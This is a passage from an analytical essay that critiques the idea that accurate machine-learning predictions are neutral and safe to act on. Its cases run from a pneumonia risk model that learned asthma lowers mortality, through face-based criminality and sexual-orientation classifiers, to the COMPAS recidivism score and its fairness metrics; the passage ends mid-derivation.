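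If the rules had picked up the pattern, the network almost certainly had too. Caruana and colleagues say that the team could have repaired the network, for instance by retraining it without the asthma variable. The team rejected the network because nobody could tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received especially intensive treatment, for example, its predictions might have led doctors to send them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the negative weight on asthma and change it.

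### What an interpretable model revealed

The 2015 study fitted a kind of model that is more flexible than logistic regression but still readable. It has the form

logit(*p*) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ),

where *p* is the patient's risk of death, each *f*ⱼ is a curve for one variable, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of variables. Because the model simply adds these pieces together, a doctor can look at a graph of each one and delete or redraw it. The pneumonia model had 56 pieces, 46 for single variables and 10 for pairs. Its AUC was 0.857, the highest of the five methods in the comparison, so making the model readable cost no accuracy here.

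The asthma pattern appeared again, along with others that the earlier team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a talk about the case, adds heart disease as another example. It says that the neural network of the 1990s had probably learned these patterns too, but nobody knew because the rule-based method had not found them. The new model also predicted a lower risk for patients with no recorded result for a common blood test, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy.

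A readable model shows what patterns it has learned but not why they exist. The researchers recognised the asthma pattern as dangerous because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia worse. A pattern would attract less attention if doctors' decisions had distorted it in the direction the researchers expected. For example, the predicted risk jumps at about age 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently and so raise their death rate, but the jump could also be an artefact of the model.

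### A correct forecast that gives bad advice

In an invented example, a hospital has records of 10,000 pneumonia patients, 1,000 of whom have asthma. Without treatment, 20% of the patients with asthma and 10% of the others would die. The hospital sends everyone with asthma to intensive care, which cuts their risk to 5%. It gives the others ordinary hospital care, which in this simplified example doesn't change their risk. A model trained on these records correctly predicts a 5% risk for patients with asthma and 10% for the others. The hospital then starts sending home anyone whose predicted risk is below 8%.

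| | Patients | Model's forecast | Deaths under current care | Risk under the new policy | Deaths under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 20% | 200 |
| No asthma | 9,000 | 10% | 900 | 10% | 900 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9.5% | 950 | 11% | 1,100 |

The new policy causes 150 extra deaths, all among patients with asthma. Testing the model on held-out records would not have revealed this danger. If the hospital had held out 3,000 records, about 300 would have been for patients with asthma, and 15 of those would have recorded a death, matching the 5% death rate that the model predicts.

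The dangerous model would even have scored better on the test than a safe one. A model that gave the untreated risks, 20% and 10%, would look badly calibrated on these records. It would also rank the two groups in the wrong order for these records, so its AUC would be 0.47, worse than guessing, compared with 0.53 for the dangerous model. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, makes the same point about the real data, where learning that asthma lowers risk helped a model achieve high test accuracy.

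Deleting asthma from the inputs would not solve the problem. The model would then give everyone a risk of 9.5%, less than half the true risk of 20% for an untreated patient with asthma. The doctors need the 20% figure, but they can't get it from the records because every patient with asthma received intensive care.

The model correctly predicts how many patients with asthma die under current care, but that makes it a bad guide to whether to withhold the care. In the notation for actions, P(death | asthma) is 5% but P(death | asthma, do(send home)) is 20%. Caruana notes that the real model would suit a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. An insurer that only wants to know how many customers will die under current care can use the 5% as it stands. Step 3 of the theory-free argument is therefore half right here, because the model found the true death rate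 under current care, but the hospital needed the rate for patients it sent home.

### Whether such models reverse causation

Sublime gives a different explanation of what goes wrong in medical uses of deep learning. Diseases cause symptoms, he argues, and a doctor uses that knowledge to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order. A network trained on symptoms and diagnoses takes in all the symptoms at once and outputs a disease, so "the direction of causation is effectively reversed". He grants that this can sometimes work better than clinical expertise, because the network may use measurements a doctor would not have considered.

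But inferring a cause from its effects is legitimate, and doctors do it too. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 have a disease, 9 of those 10 have a cough, and so do 99 of the other 990. A person with a cough then has the disease with probability 9/108, or about 8%. This calculation uses the cough to predict the disease, but it doesn't imply that coughs cause the disease. If someone stopped the patient's cough with syrup and then recalculated, the estimate would fall to about 0.1%, because only 1 of the 892 people without a cough has the disease. The new estimate would be misleading, because the syrup doesn't cure the disease.

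One of the eight pneumonia models, a simple Bayesian one, calculated the chance of death by working back from how common each finding was among patients who died and among those who survived. As a causal account this is absurd, since a patient's later death cannot cause a fast breathing rate on arrival. But the model predicted about as well as the others, which shows how little the direction of calculation matters for accuracy.

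The asthma error is not reversed causation either. Asthma comes before the death or survival that the model predicts, and it affects which one occurs, partly by leading doctors to use intensive care. The error arises when people act on the score in a way that removes this care.

Sublime's claim that such systems ignore mechanisms is better supported. For example, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied heavily on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Inferring cancer from ink is reasonable if a doctor has already examined the patient, but the network was supposed to help with that examination, before any ink had been drawn.

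### Errors that monitoring or testing can miss

In the asthma example, the hospital could discover its mistake by monitoring the model, but only after people had died. The AUC would fall from 0.53 to 0.45, and 20% of patients with asthma would die instead of the expected 5%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues are more concerned about what they call harmful self-fulfilling prophecies, such as the radiotherapy model whose AUC rose as more patients died.

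A pneumonia model could become a self-fulfilling prophecy if a hospital short of intensive-care beds reserved them for patients with good predicted survival, because deaths among the patients without beds would seem to confirm the forecasts. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful policies of this general kind can arise without unusually large treatment effects, and that the AUC can rise by more than 0.1. A model's performance on the old records does not affect whether it is harmful in this way.

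Some doctors already use predictions like this. Prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that is unlikely to help. The accuracy of the scores cannot show whether withholding treatment is right for those patients. American and European regulators plan to monitor medical AI after its release, but van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that their guidance mostly concerns predictive performance.

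Any model that fits the pneumonia records well enough will learn the asthma pattern. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a separate problem, in which the data do not determine what a model learns. Breiman had already found that equally accurate models can differ in which variables they treat as important. D'Amour and colleagues showed that such models can also behave very differently in use, even if the only difference between them is the random numbers used to start their training. They found the problem in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

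Suppose every patient with asthma in a hospital's records was wheezing on arrival, and nobody else was. One network might link the low death rate to asthma and another to wheezing. The two networks would give the same prediction for every patient in the test set. At a clinic where many people wheeze for other reasons, the second network would wrongly rate those people as low risk.

Correcting the asthma pattern lowers accuracy on the hospital's records, but when several models score equally well, developers may be able to pick a safer one without losing accuracy. To find it, they need what D'Amour and colleagues call stress tests, such as comparing results across groups of patients or changing one input to see whether the prediction responds sensibly.

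A test of this kind could have exposed the asthma pattern even in the unreadable neural network. The researchers could have changed "no asthma" to "asthma" in a patient's record and seen the predicted risk fall. They could have done the same for all 46 variables, although there are also 1,035 pairs of variables to test. This weakens the case for insisting on readable models, but someone would still have to know which changes in the prediction were medically wrong.

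### How trials, outside tests and causal methods can help

The pneumonia researchers knew that predicting a patient's risk was different from advising on where to treat them. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) used the same 14,199 patients and warned that all of them had been in hospital. Using a model built from their records to decide who could be treated at home therefore meant assuming that patients at low risk in hospital would be at no higher risk at home. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues called high accuracy a "necessary, but insufficient, condition" for a useful decision aid and stated much the same assumption, which fails in the asthma case.

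Testing a model at other hospitals can reveal the error if doctors there treat patients differently, but the model will pass if they also send people with asthma to intensive care. The original records already came from 78 hospitals in 23 states and still contained the pattern.

The 2005 study improved on this by including patients whom doctors had treated at home. Its neural network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and five of those (1.3%) died or became gravely ill. The doctors had sent only 280 patients home, and five of those (1.8%) died or became gravely ill. Cooper and colleagues estimated that following the network could save about $1.5 billion a year in the United States.

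However, 132 of the 394 patients the network would have treated at home had been in hospital, and the study assumed that they would have done just as well at home. If three more of them had come to harm at home, the network's rate would have been 2.0%, higher than the doctors'. Cooper and colleagues described the results as preliminary for reasons like this.

Causal methods address the gap by estimating each patient's risk with and without a treatment. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (Krijthe, Peek and colleagues, 2025) warns of "causal blind spots" when doctors use ordinary prediction models to choose treatments. But causal methods need either a large trial or records that include every important reason for the doctors' choices, and they need similar patients who received different care. In the invented hospital, every patient with asthma received intensive care, so no method could estimate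 their risk without it from the records alone, though a careful analyst would notice that the comparison was missing.

A randomised trial of the model itself requires less theory. It would be unethical to assign pneumonia patients to home or hospital at random, so Cooper and colleagues suggested randomly choosing which doctors could see the model's predictions. The 2005 study cites a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving doctors a model's mortality predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients.

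A more recent example is a Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening, which Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though this could have been due to chance. The trial measured what happened when radiologists used the system, which a test on old images could not have done.

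Even a trial can miss harm to a small group. With the invented numbers above, if a trial split 1,743 patients into equal halves, the expected number of deaths would be about 83 without the model and 96 with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. Among the roughly 87 patients with asthma in each half, the expected number would be about 4 without the model and 17 with it. Researchers who compared those patients separately would probably discover the problem. But if they compared dozens of groups without a reason to suspect any of them, they would also find some differences due to chance, and would need medical knowledge or another trial to tell which were real.

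## Reading criminality and character from faces

The pneumonia researchers recognised the asthma pattern as a mistake because they had medical knowledge, but nobody has comparable knowledge of what a criminal's face should look like. Some researchers have treated this lack of knowledge as an advantage. They reason, as in step 2 of the theory-free argument, that a computer that learns from photographs alone cannot share the prejudices of people who have tried to judge character from faces.

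Physiognomy, the practice of inferring character from a person's features, goes back thousands of years. In the nineteenth century the Italian doctor Cesare Lombroso studied the anatomy of hundreds of criminals and claimed that criminals are born that way and can be identified by their jaw, forehead and ears. Criminologists had abandoned his theory by the middle of the twentieth century. Researchers in this tradition were already promoting freedom from theory as a strength. According to Andrews and colleagues, Francis Galton, who founded the eugenics movement, believed in "gathering as many facts as possible without any theory" that might prejudice a neutral view of them.

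### A classifier for criminals

In November 2016, Wu and Zhang's *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images* reported that a computer could tell criminals from other people by their faces. The researchers had collected 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, without facial hair, scars or other markings. Of these, 1,126 showed men in ordinary occupations, and an automated program had gathered them from the internet. The other 730 showed men whom the researchers classed as criminals, although 330 of them were only wanted suspects. Wu and Zhang cropped each picture to the face and upper neck, removed the colour and evened out the brightness.

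They then trained four kinds of classifier on nine-tenths of the photographs and tested them on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every photograph had been tested. The best was a convolutional neural network, a design common in image recognition. It classified 89.51% of the photographs correctly and had an AUC of 0.954. Always guessing "non-criminal" would have been right about 61% of the time, so the network had found some difference between the two sets of photographs.

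Wu and Zhang also wrote that a classifier, unlike a human judge, has "no biases whatsoever" due to past experience, race, religion, political doctrine, gender or age. They thought it would be hard to find a more convincing test of whether faces reveal character, because low accuracy would have refuted the idea. Even if that is so, high accuracy does not prove the idea, because it can have other explanations.

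They expected a hostile reception and tried to refute the result themselves. They randomly labelled the same photographs positive or negative, with equal probability, and trained and tested the classifiers again. Average accuracy fell to 48%, about chance. Random labels on photographs of Chinese women and of white men and women gave similar results. They concluded that only an "intrinsic separability" of the criminals and non-criminals could explain the difference between about 50% accuracy with random labels and almost 90% with the real ones.

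The test is good evidence against overfitting, the learning of quirks in the training examples that do not carry over to new cases. If a flaw in the procedure had rewarded memorisation, the classifiers should have scored well on random labels too, since a flexible network can memorise those just as easily. Andrews and colleagues go too far in objecting that nobody can control for overfitting with fewer than 2,000 images. In a test on 1,856 held-out photographs, chance would rarely move the accuracy by more than about two percentage points, and the network beat the 61% baseline by almost 29 points.

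However, shuffling the labels cannot expose a confounder. Suppose that every police photograph is slightly blurred and every internet photograph is sharp. A classifier that detects only blur will score 100% with the true labels. After the shuffle, about half of the blurred photographs carry each label, so blur predicts nothing and the score falls to 50%. The score of a classifier that detected real signs of criminality in the bones of the face would fall in the same way, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything in the photographs. A more useful test would have been whether the network could separate two groups of law-abiding men whose photographs came from different sources.

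### What the network probably detected

The biologist Carl Bergstrom and the information scientist Jevin West, who teach a course on misleading uses of data, offered a simpler explanation in Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*. The non-criminals' photographs came from websites, where somebody had probably chosen them to make a good impression, whereas the police, who supplied the criminals' photographs, had no such aim.

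The facial measurements fit this explanation. Wu and Zhang found that, on average, the criminals' upper lips were about 20% more curved than the non-criminals', the angle from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth was about 23% smaller, and the inner corners of the eyes were about 6% closer together. (Their text swaps the first two percentages, but the order given here matches the averages they list.) Smiling widens the mouth and straightens the upper lip, which would produce the two large differences, though not obviously the small one. In the six sample photographs they published, the three criminals frown or scowl and the three non-criminals smile faintly.

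Bergstrom and West also objected to the labels. Even if the network had found something in the structure of the face, it might have learned who gets convicted rather than who commits crimes. Studies, mostly of American trials, suggest that juries are more likely to convict unattractive defendants. If Chinese courts have a similar bias, a network trained on their verdicts would learn it, and reproducing that bias would raise the network's accuracy score.

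Bergstrom and West reached this diagnosis by thinking about how the photographs and labels had arisen, without examining the network. Such thinking is part of theory in the broad sense. Their explanation is still a hypothesis, because they had seen only the six sample faces and some composite images, and they acknowledged that they could not be certain.

Wu and Zhang's reply, *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (May 2017), strengthened their critics' case. They said that they had controlled for obvious smiles and that their Chinese students and colleagues saw the non-criminal faces as more relaxed, not as smiling. But a relaxed expression, like a smile, is not a fixed feature of a face, and they admitted that they had not controlled for such faint differences. They confirmed that the criminals' pictures were government identity portraits, whereas organisations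 such as law firms and estate agents had taken most of the others for their websites. They called it "a serious oversight" to have treated convictions as the truth about who is a criminal. They also had no information about the men's social status and expected accuracy to drop if they could control for it.

The network was given only the cropped faces, so the critics who suggested that it was detecting the white collars visible in the sample pictures were wrong on that point. Andrews and colleagues still mentioned the men's clothing in 2024.

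Despite these concessions, Wu and Zhang kept the phrase "no biases whatsoever" in the revised paper attached to their reply. In the reply, they say more carefully that automated judgement is more objective if the labels are free of human bias. That version is easier to defend, but it abandons step 2. Whether the model is prejudiced would then depend on how police and courts produced the labels, and leaving out theory would not correct any bias in them.

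### How many innocent people such a system would accuse

Wu and Zhang opposed any practical use of their classifier, and they accused journalists of ignoring the base rate. They calculated the chance that a man whom the classifier flags is really a criminal, taking 0.36% as the crime rate in China. With *C* for a criminal, *N* for a non-criminal and + for a flag,

P(*C* | +) = P(+ | *C*)P(*C*) / [P(+ | *C*)P(*C*) + P(+ | *N*)P(*N*)]

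= (0.89 × 0.0036) / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 4.4%.

In the study's sample, where 39% of the men counted as criminals, the same error rates would give a precision of about 89%. Most of this apparent reliability came from the sample's unusually high share of criminals.

Sublime tried to estimate the harm on a larger scale by imagining that a city's surveillance cameras scan everyone once. For London, he assumed a population of 9.6 million, of whom 1% to 2% are offenders. In one scenario, with accuracy, precision and recall all at 95%, he calculated 4,800 to 9,600 false positives, whom he described as people the system would wrongly convict.

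These assumptions contradict one another. If 1% of Londoners are offenders, there are 96,000 of them, and 95% recall means that the system flags 91,200. A precision of 95% then allows only 4,800 false positives. Together with the 4,800 offenders whom the system misses, that makes 9,600 errors among 9.6 million people, so the accuracy is 99.9%. Yet Sublime also lists 480,000 misclassified people, which is what 95% accuracy would mean. The numbers become consistent if the system wrongly flags 5% of innocent people:

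| | If precision is 95% | If the false positive rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders flagged | 91,200 | 91,200 |
| Offenders missed | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Innocent people flagged | 4,800 | 475,200 |
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 95% |
| Precision | 95% | 16% |

To reach 95% precision, the system could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 2,000. A system with the 95% accuracy Sublime had in mind would flag almost a hundred times as many innocent people as he calculated, so his error makes his warning much too mild. Even that figure holds only if the classifier works as well on people in the street as on its test photographs. There is no reason to expect this if Wu and Zhang's network mainly separated police portraits from company portraits.

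### Harrisburg University's claim of no racial bias

In May 2020 Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced that two professors and a doctoral student had developed software to predict from a picture of someone's face whether they were a criminal. Machine Learning Times' *An Algorithm That ‘Predicts’ Criminality Based on a Face Sparks a Furor* (2020) quotes the announcement's claim of "80 percent accuracy and with no racial bias". One of the professors, Nathaniel Ashby, said that they aimed to identify threats "without bias" and to produce tools for law enforcement and the military that were "less impacted by implicit biases and emotional responses", according to Biometric Update's *Biometric software that allegedly predicts criminals based on their face*. The researchers came close to making the full theory-free argument, since they presented both accuracy and freedom from prejudice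 as reasons to act on the predictions.

People in the biometrics industry were among the first to object, and the university took the announcement down. A coalition of researchers then wrote an open letter to Springer Nature, which reportedly planned to publish the paper. Legal IT Insider's *Heavyweight AI research group says using biometric data to predict criminality* quotes their argument that "the category of 'criminality' itself is racially biased". Springer answered that it had rejected the paper after peer review. MIT Technology Review's *AI researchers say scientific publishers help perpetuate racist algorithms* (2020) reports that the publisher later said the series editor had made the decision on 16 June and told the paper's researchers on 22 June. The university said its staff were revising the paper, and neither it nor the co-author whom the magazine contacted would supply a copy.

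Neither half of the claim means much without the paper. An accuracy of 80% is hard to judge without knowing what share of the people tested were criminals. "No racial bias" could mean that the error rates were equal for each race, but that would be weak evidence of fairness if the labels came from arrests. Suppose that 100 Black men and 100 white men commit the same offence, and the police arrest 60 of the Black men and 30 of the white men. A model that predicts these arrests perfectly makes no errors in either group when checked against the arrest records, but it flags twice as many Black men as white men for the same conduct. The letter's objection therefore applies to any such system whose labels come from biased policing, however the developer trains it.

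### Sexual orientation and the hormone theory

Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski went a step further in their 2018 study of sexual orientation, taking a network's accuracy as evidence for a biological theory. Their classifier used photographs people had posted of themselves online and scored 81% for men and 71% for women, better than human judges. These figures are AUCs, not the percentage of people classified correctly. They also trained a second network to tell men from women and treated its output as a measure of how feminine a face was. By this measure, gay men's faces were more feminine than straight men's, and lesbians' faces were more masculine than straight women's.

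The prenatal hormone theory attributes same-sex attraction to unusual exposure to hormones such as testosterone before birth, which would also affect the shape of the face. In a preprint, Wang and Kosinski said that their results gave "strong support" to this theory. In the published version they called the results only consistent with it. Andrews and colleagues answer that the network could have relied on glasses, makeup and facial hair, and above all on the angle from which people had photographed themselves. The weight of the evidence depends on how well each explanation predicts it:

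new odds of the hormone theory = old odds × P(result | hormones) / P(result | grooming and pose).

If gay and straight people groom and photograph themselves somewhat differently, a network should be able to tell their pictures apart whether or not hormones affect their faces. The accuracy score is then about as likely in either case, so it hardly changes the odds that hormones affect faces, no matter how high it is.

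Andrews and colleagues also call the finding about femininity circular, arguing that if a network can tell gay faces from straight ones, gay faces must deviate from the norm for their gender. This does not follow, because gay men could have differed only by wearing glasses more often, which need not have made their faces look more feminine. The better objection is that a network trained to tell men from women will also respond to beards and makeup, so its output does not measure the shape of the face alone.

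John Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2019) confirmed the prediction but not the theory. On 20,910 new photographs from dating websites, his neural network was right for 68% of men and 77% of women. Another model that saw only heavily blurred faces was right for 63% and 72%, which suggests that much of the information lies in colour and brightness. But his models' predictions held steady when people changed their makeup, glasses, facial hair or the tilt of their head. This is evidence against the confounders that critics had named, but it does not show how much the predictions depended on the face itself and how much on lifestyle and presentation.

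Kosinski later tried to remove such confounders in a study of political orientation, published in 2024 with Wang and Poruz Khambatta. They photographed students under controlled conditions, and the correlation between predicted and actual political views was only 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Liberals appeared to have smaller lower faces. Andrews and colleagues point out that tilting the head forward also makes the lower face look smaller, and suggest repeating the experiment with a bite bar, a device that holds the jaw still. Proposing this test required some knowledge of faces and cameras, though not a complete biological theory.

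Accurate predictions can do harm too, whether or not the theory behind them is mistaken. Andrews and colleagues count 63 countries that outlawed homosexuality in 2024, 11 of which could punish it with death. A government that wanted to find gay people would not care whether a classifier had detected hormones or hairstyles, and the classifier would do harm because its predictions were accurate. This is a problem for step 4 that better causal research would not solve.

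### Personality and pay among MBA graduates

The most careful recent work in this area concerns jobs. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) studied 96,909 people who graduated from leading American business schools between 2000 and 2023. They ran each person's LinkedIn photograph through a network that estimates the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Other researchers had trained the network on volunteers' photographs and their answers to a personality questionnaire. In an early validation, its estimates correlated with the volunteers' answers at between 0.14 and 0.36, which means they accounted for between 2% and 13% of the variation in how people described themselves.

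The researchers fitted a regression of pay on the five traits and used it to rank people from the least to the most "desirable" personality. The top fifth of men earned 8.4% more than the bottom fifth in their first job after graduating, and the top fifth of women earned 11.8% more. After the researchers controlled for race, age, attractiveness, business school and features of the photograph such as smiling and glasses, the gaps shrank to 4.3% for men and 4.7% for women. By comparison, the pay gap between Black and white graduates was 3.5% for men and 7.3% for women.

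These differences are large enough to matter to an employer who compares thousands of applicants, but they reveal little about any one person. The researchers acknowledge that the traits, like school rank and test scores, leave the vast majority of the variation unexplained. They also did not observe anyone's actual pay, which the company that supplied the data had estimated from each person's job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. The study therefore shows more about which kinds of job people with certain faces get than about how their pay compares with that of colleagues in the same post.

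It is also unclear what the network detects. The researchers had a second photograph of some graduates, taken for a school directory about eight years earlier on average, and the two pictures gave similar results. The network is therefore responding to something fairly stable, but this need not be personality. If employers like a certain kind of face, people who have it will get better jobs, and a score based on faces will predict their success even if they are no more conscientious than anyone else. An employer who used the score to choose staff could then be automatically applying other employers' preferences for certain faces. Guenzel and colleagues mention genes, hormones and other people's reactions as possible links between face and personality, but leave the mechanism to other researchers.

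The researchers do not argue that accuracy makes the technique fair. They describe it as "statistical discrimination in its most fundamental form", because it judges people by features they can hardly change. They think a developer could program such a system to give equal outcomes to each race and sex. But it would still reject one white man in favour of another because of his face, which they say violates respect for individuality. It would also give people less reason to improve, because someone who worked hard to become more conscientious might look no different.

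The abstract of the March 2025 version called the measure "suitable for wide adoption in academic research and hiring processes", although the paper itself said it did not advocate using the measure in hiring. The abstract of the later version by Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) no longer contains the phrase, and adds that people earn more when their estimated traits suit their occupation. In *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary?*, a Knowledge at Wharton article about the research, the team again say that nobody should take it as support for using such scores in employment decisions.

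### Theories that nobody states

Andrews and colleagues think the deeper fault in these studies is their unstated theory. Every inference from data relies on some theory, and if researchers don't state theirs, nobody tests it before people act on the results. Wu and Zhang, for example, had to assume that a police record marks a lasting trait, that the trait shows in the face, and that their two sets of photographs were otherwise comparable. If they had written down the third assumption, they would probably have noticed it was doubtful. Instead they described their method as free of human factors, which discouraged them from looking for any.

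The developers of a network that supposedly recognises autism, drug addiction and criminality from faces reported 89.5% accuracy on images "gathered from the web". Andrews and colleagues suspect that the developers typed each category into a search engine. A search for "criminal" returns mugshots, and a search for "autism" returns many pictures of people with Down syndrome or other chromosomal conditions, who look different for reasons unrelated to autism. All the sample pictures of autistic people in the developers' paper seemed to show people with such conditions. The network could score well on held-out images from the same searches without having learned anything about autism.

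Other researchers used a similar collection of more than 2,900 photographs of children, half of them labelled autistic. A retired engineer had downloaded the photographs from websites about autism. The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks* reports that the publisher had retracted five papers based on these photographs and planned to retract 33 more.

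The argument is convincing for studies that claim to reveal a hidden trait. Andrews and colleagues go too far when they extend it to decisions in general and say that anyone who acts on a model's output accepts a causal interpretation of it. A judge can use a forecast of missed hearings without any view about why some defendants stay away. Andrews and colleagues' claim that a supervised model always predicts the judgement of whoever supplied the labels is true of "criminal" and "autistic" in these datasets, but much less true of a death in a hospital's records.

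### Whether algorithms can be free of values

Wu and Zhang's labels and photographs were so flawed that a defender of step 2 could blame them for all of the study's problems and still maintain that a well-designed algorithm is neutral. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues that a neutral algorithm is impossible even in principle. Johnson sets aside biased data and self-interested engineers and asks whether even a superhuman engineer could build a learning program without relying on social or moral values.

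Johnson starts from the fact, familiar from the no-free-lunch theorems, that no program can learn from data without further assumptions. Defenders of neutrality reply that engineers can restrict themselves to "epistemic" values, which help people find the truth, such as accuracy, simplicity and consistency with accepted theory. Johnson, following the philosopher Helen Longino, denies that anyone can separate these from social values. For example, someone who thinks that accepted theories have ignored women has a reason to prefer novel theories to consistent ones, and someone who prefers consistency is also taking a side, perhaps without noticing.

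A simple choice can also contain a social assumption. In 1992 American regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien with one recommended dose for both sexes. A single dose was simpler, but it took men's bodies as the standard. About twenty years later, researchers found that doctors had been prescribing women almost twice the appropriate dose, and that many women still had enough of the drug in their blood the next morning to make driving dangerous.

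A second argument is that any prediction can be wrong, and how sure one must be before acting on it depends on how bad a mistake would be. A program that detects people to switch on an office light can be allowed more errors than one that stops a car from hitting them. Accuracy alone cannot determine how many errors are acceptable, so Philadelphia's officials had to decide how many false alarms to accept for each killer they identified.

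The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg accepts much of this conclusion but rejects the first argument for it. He argues in *Values in Machine Learning* that the assumptions beyond the data can simply be beliefs about the facts. For example, a chemist who finds that one sample of a salt forms crystals of a certain shape may infer that all samples do, because the chemist believes that each crystalline substance has a single characteristic shape. In Bayesian terms, that belief is part of the prior, the probabilities that one assigns before seeing the evidence. No prior is neutral, but the chemist chose this one because it seemed true, not because it served a social aim. The lack of an ultimate justification for such beliefs doesn't show that they depend on social values, because if nothing can ultimately justify induction, as Hume argued, then social values can't either.

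Sterkenburg separates the learning step from the choices of what to predict, which data to use and how heavily to penalise each kind of error. He agrees that values influence those choices, and he does not conclude that real systems are neutral. In practice, engineers cannot keep the learning step and those choices fully apart. His disagreement with Johnson is therefore narrow, and his argument is the stronger one on that point. The Ambien case also fits his account, because the assumption that men and women process the drug alike was a factual mistake that a trial could have exposed, even if social attitudes explain why nobody checked.

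Step 2 fails whether Sterkenburg or Johnson is right. If Sterkenburg is right, the assumptions that fill the gap in a face classifier can be purely factual, but they can still be false, and people may believe them out of prejudice. If Johnson is right, every such system contains values, but not every value is a prejudice. For example, a developer improves the system by building in the moral judgement that accusing an innocent man is much worse than missing a guilty one.

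## COMPAS and equal accuracy as evidence of fairness

Wu and Zhang thought their classifier had no biases because it had learned from photographs alone. A more careful defender of step 4 would check that a score is equally accurate for every group of people before calling it fair. The best-known test case for this standard is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a risk score that Northpointe, now trading as equivant, sells to American courts.

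COMPAS rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The scores come from a questionnaire that covers earlier arrests, work, housing, drug use, personality, and crime among friends and family, but not race. Some courts use the scores in sentencing or parole. Broward County in Florida used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

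In May 2016 ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the non-profit news organisation, reported that the score was biased against Black defendants. The company had not published its formula, so the journalists could only compare its scores with what happened later. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. They obtained the scores of everyone whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They counted someone as a reoffender if police arrested that person for a new crime within two years, and they treated medium and high scores together as a flag. For the Black and white defendants whom they could follow, the results were:

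| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

COMPAS was about equally accurate for the two groups, but its mistakes went in opposite directions. Among people whom police did not arrest again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged. Among those whom police did arrest again, white defendants were far more likely to have a low score. White defendants therefore had a higher false negative rate, which is the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses, or one minus recall.

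Some critics thought that ProPublica should have counted only high scores as a flag. Under that stricter definition, the false positive rates fall to 16% and 5%, and the ratio between them increases.

Northpointe answered that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measures. The company pointed out that COMPAS ranked defendants about equally well within each race, as measured by the AUC, and that its precision was about the same for Black and white defendants. ProPublica's own figures largely support this. On a measure closely related to the AUC, COMPAS scored 62.5% for white defendants and 62.3% for Black defendants, and its precision was slightly higher for Black defendants. In its reply, ProPublica granted that these figures might satisfy judges, who are the product's main customers, but said that things look different "from the perspective of the defendants". Judges want to know how likely a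 flagged person is to reoffend, which is what precision measures, while a defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate.

A score can also be equally accurate for everyone and still be mediocre. Northpointe cites a rule of thumb that an AUC of at least 0.70 is satisfactory, and ProPublica's figures are well short of that. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with people who had no expertise in criminal justice. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) cites this study for the finding that COMPAS is right about 65% of the time, roughly as often as the lay people. Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula using only age and the number of previous convictions did as well as COMPAS.

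Their study described COMPAS as using 137 inputs. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected that most of these items record a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score, and that the study lacked an independent validation sample. The objection about inputs, if correct, makes the success of a two-input formula less surprising but does not negate it.

### Why both sides' figures could be right

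ProPublica and Northpointe were describing the same table. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that their measures are bound together by arithmetic. Suppose a group has *N* people and a base rate of *p*, and write PPV (positive predictive value) for precision and FNR and FPR for the false negative and false positive rates. The number of people who have the outcome is *pN*, and the model correctly flags a share 1 − FNR of them, so

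TP = *pN* × (1 − FNR).

By the definition of precision, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for every correct one, which gives

FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

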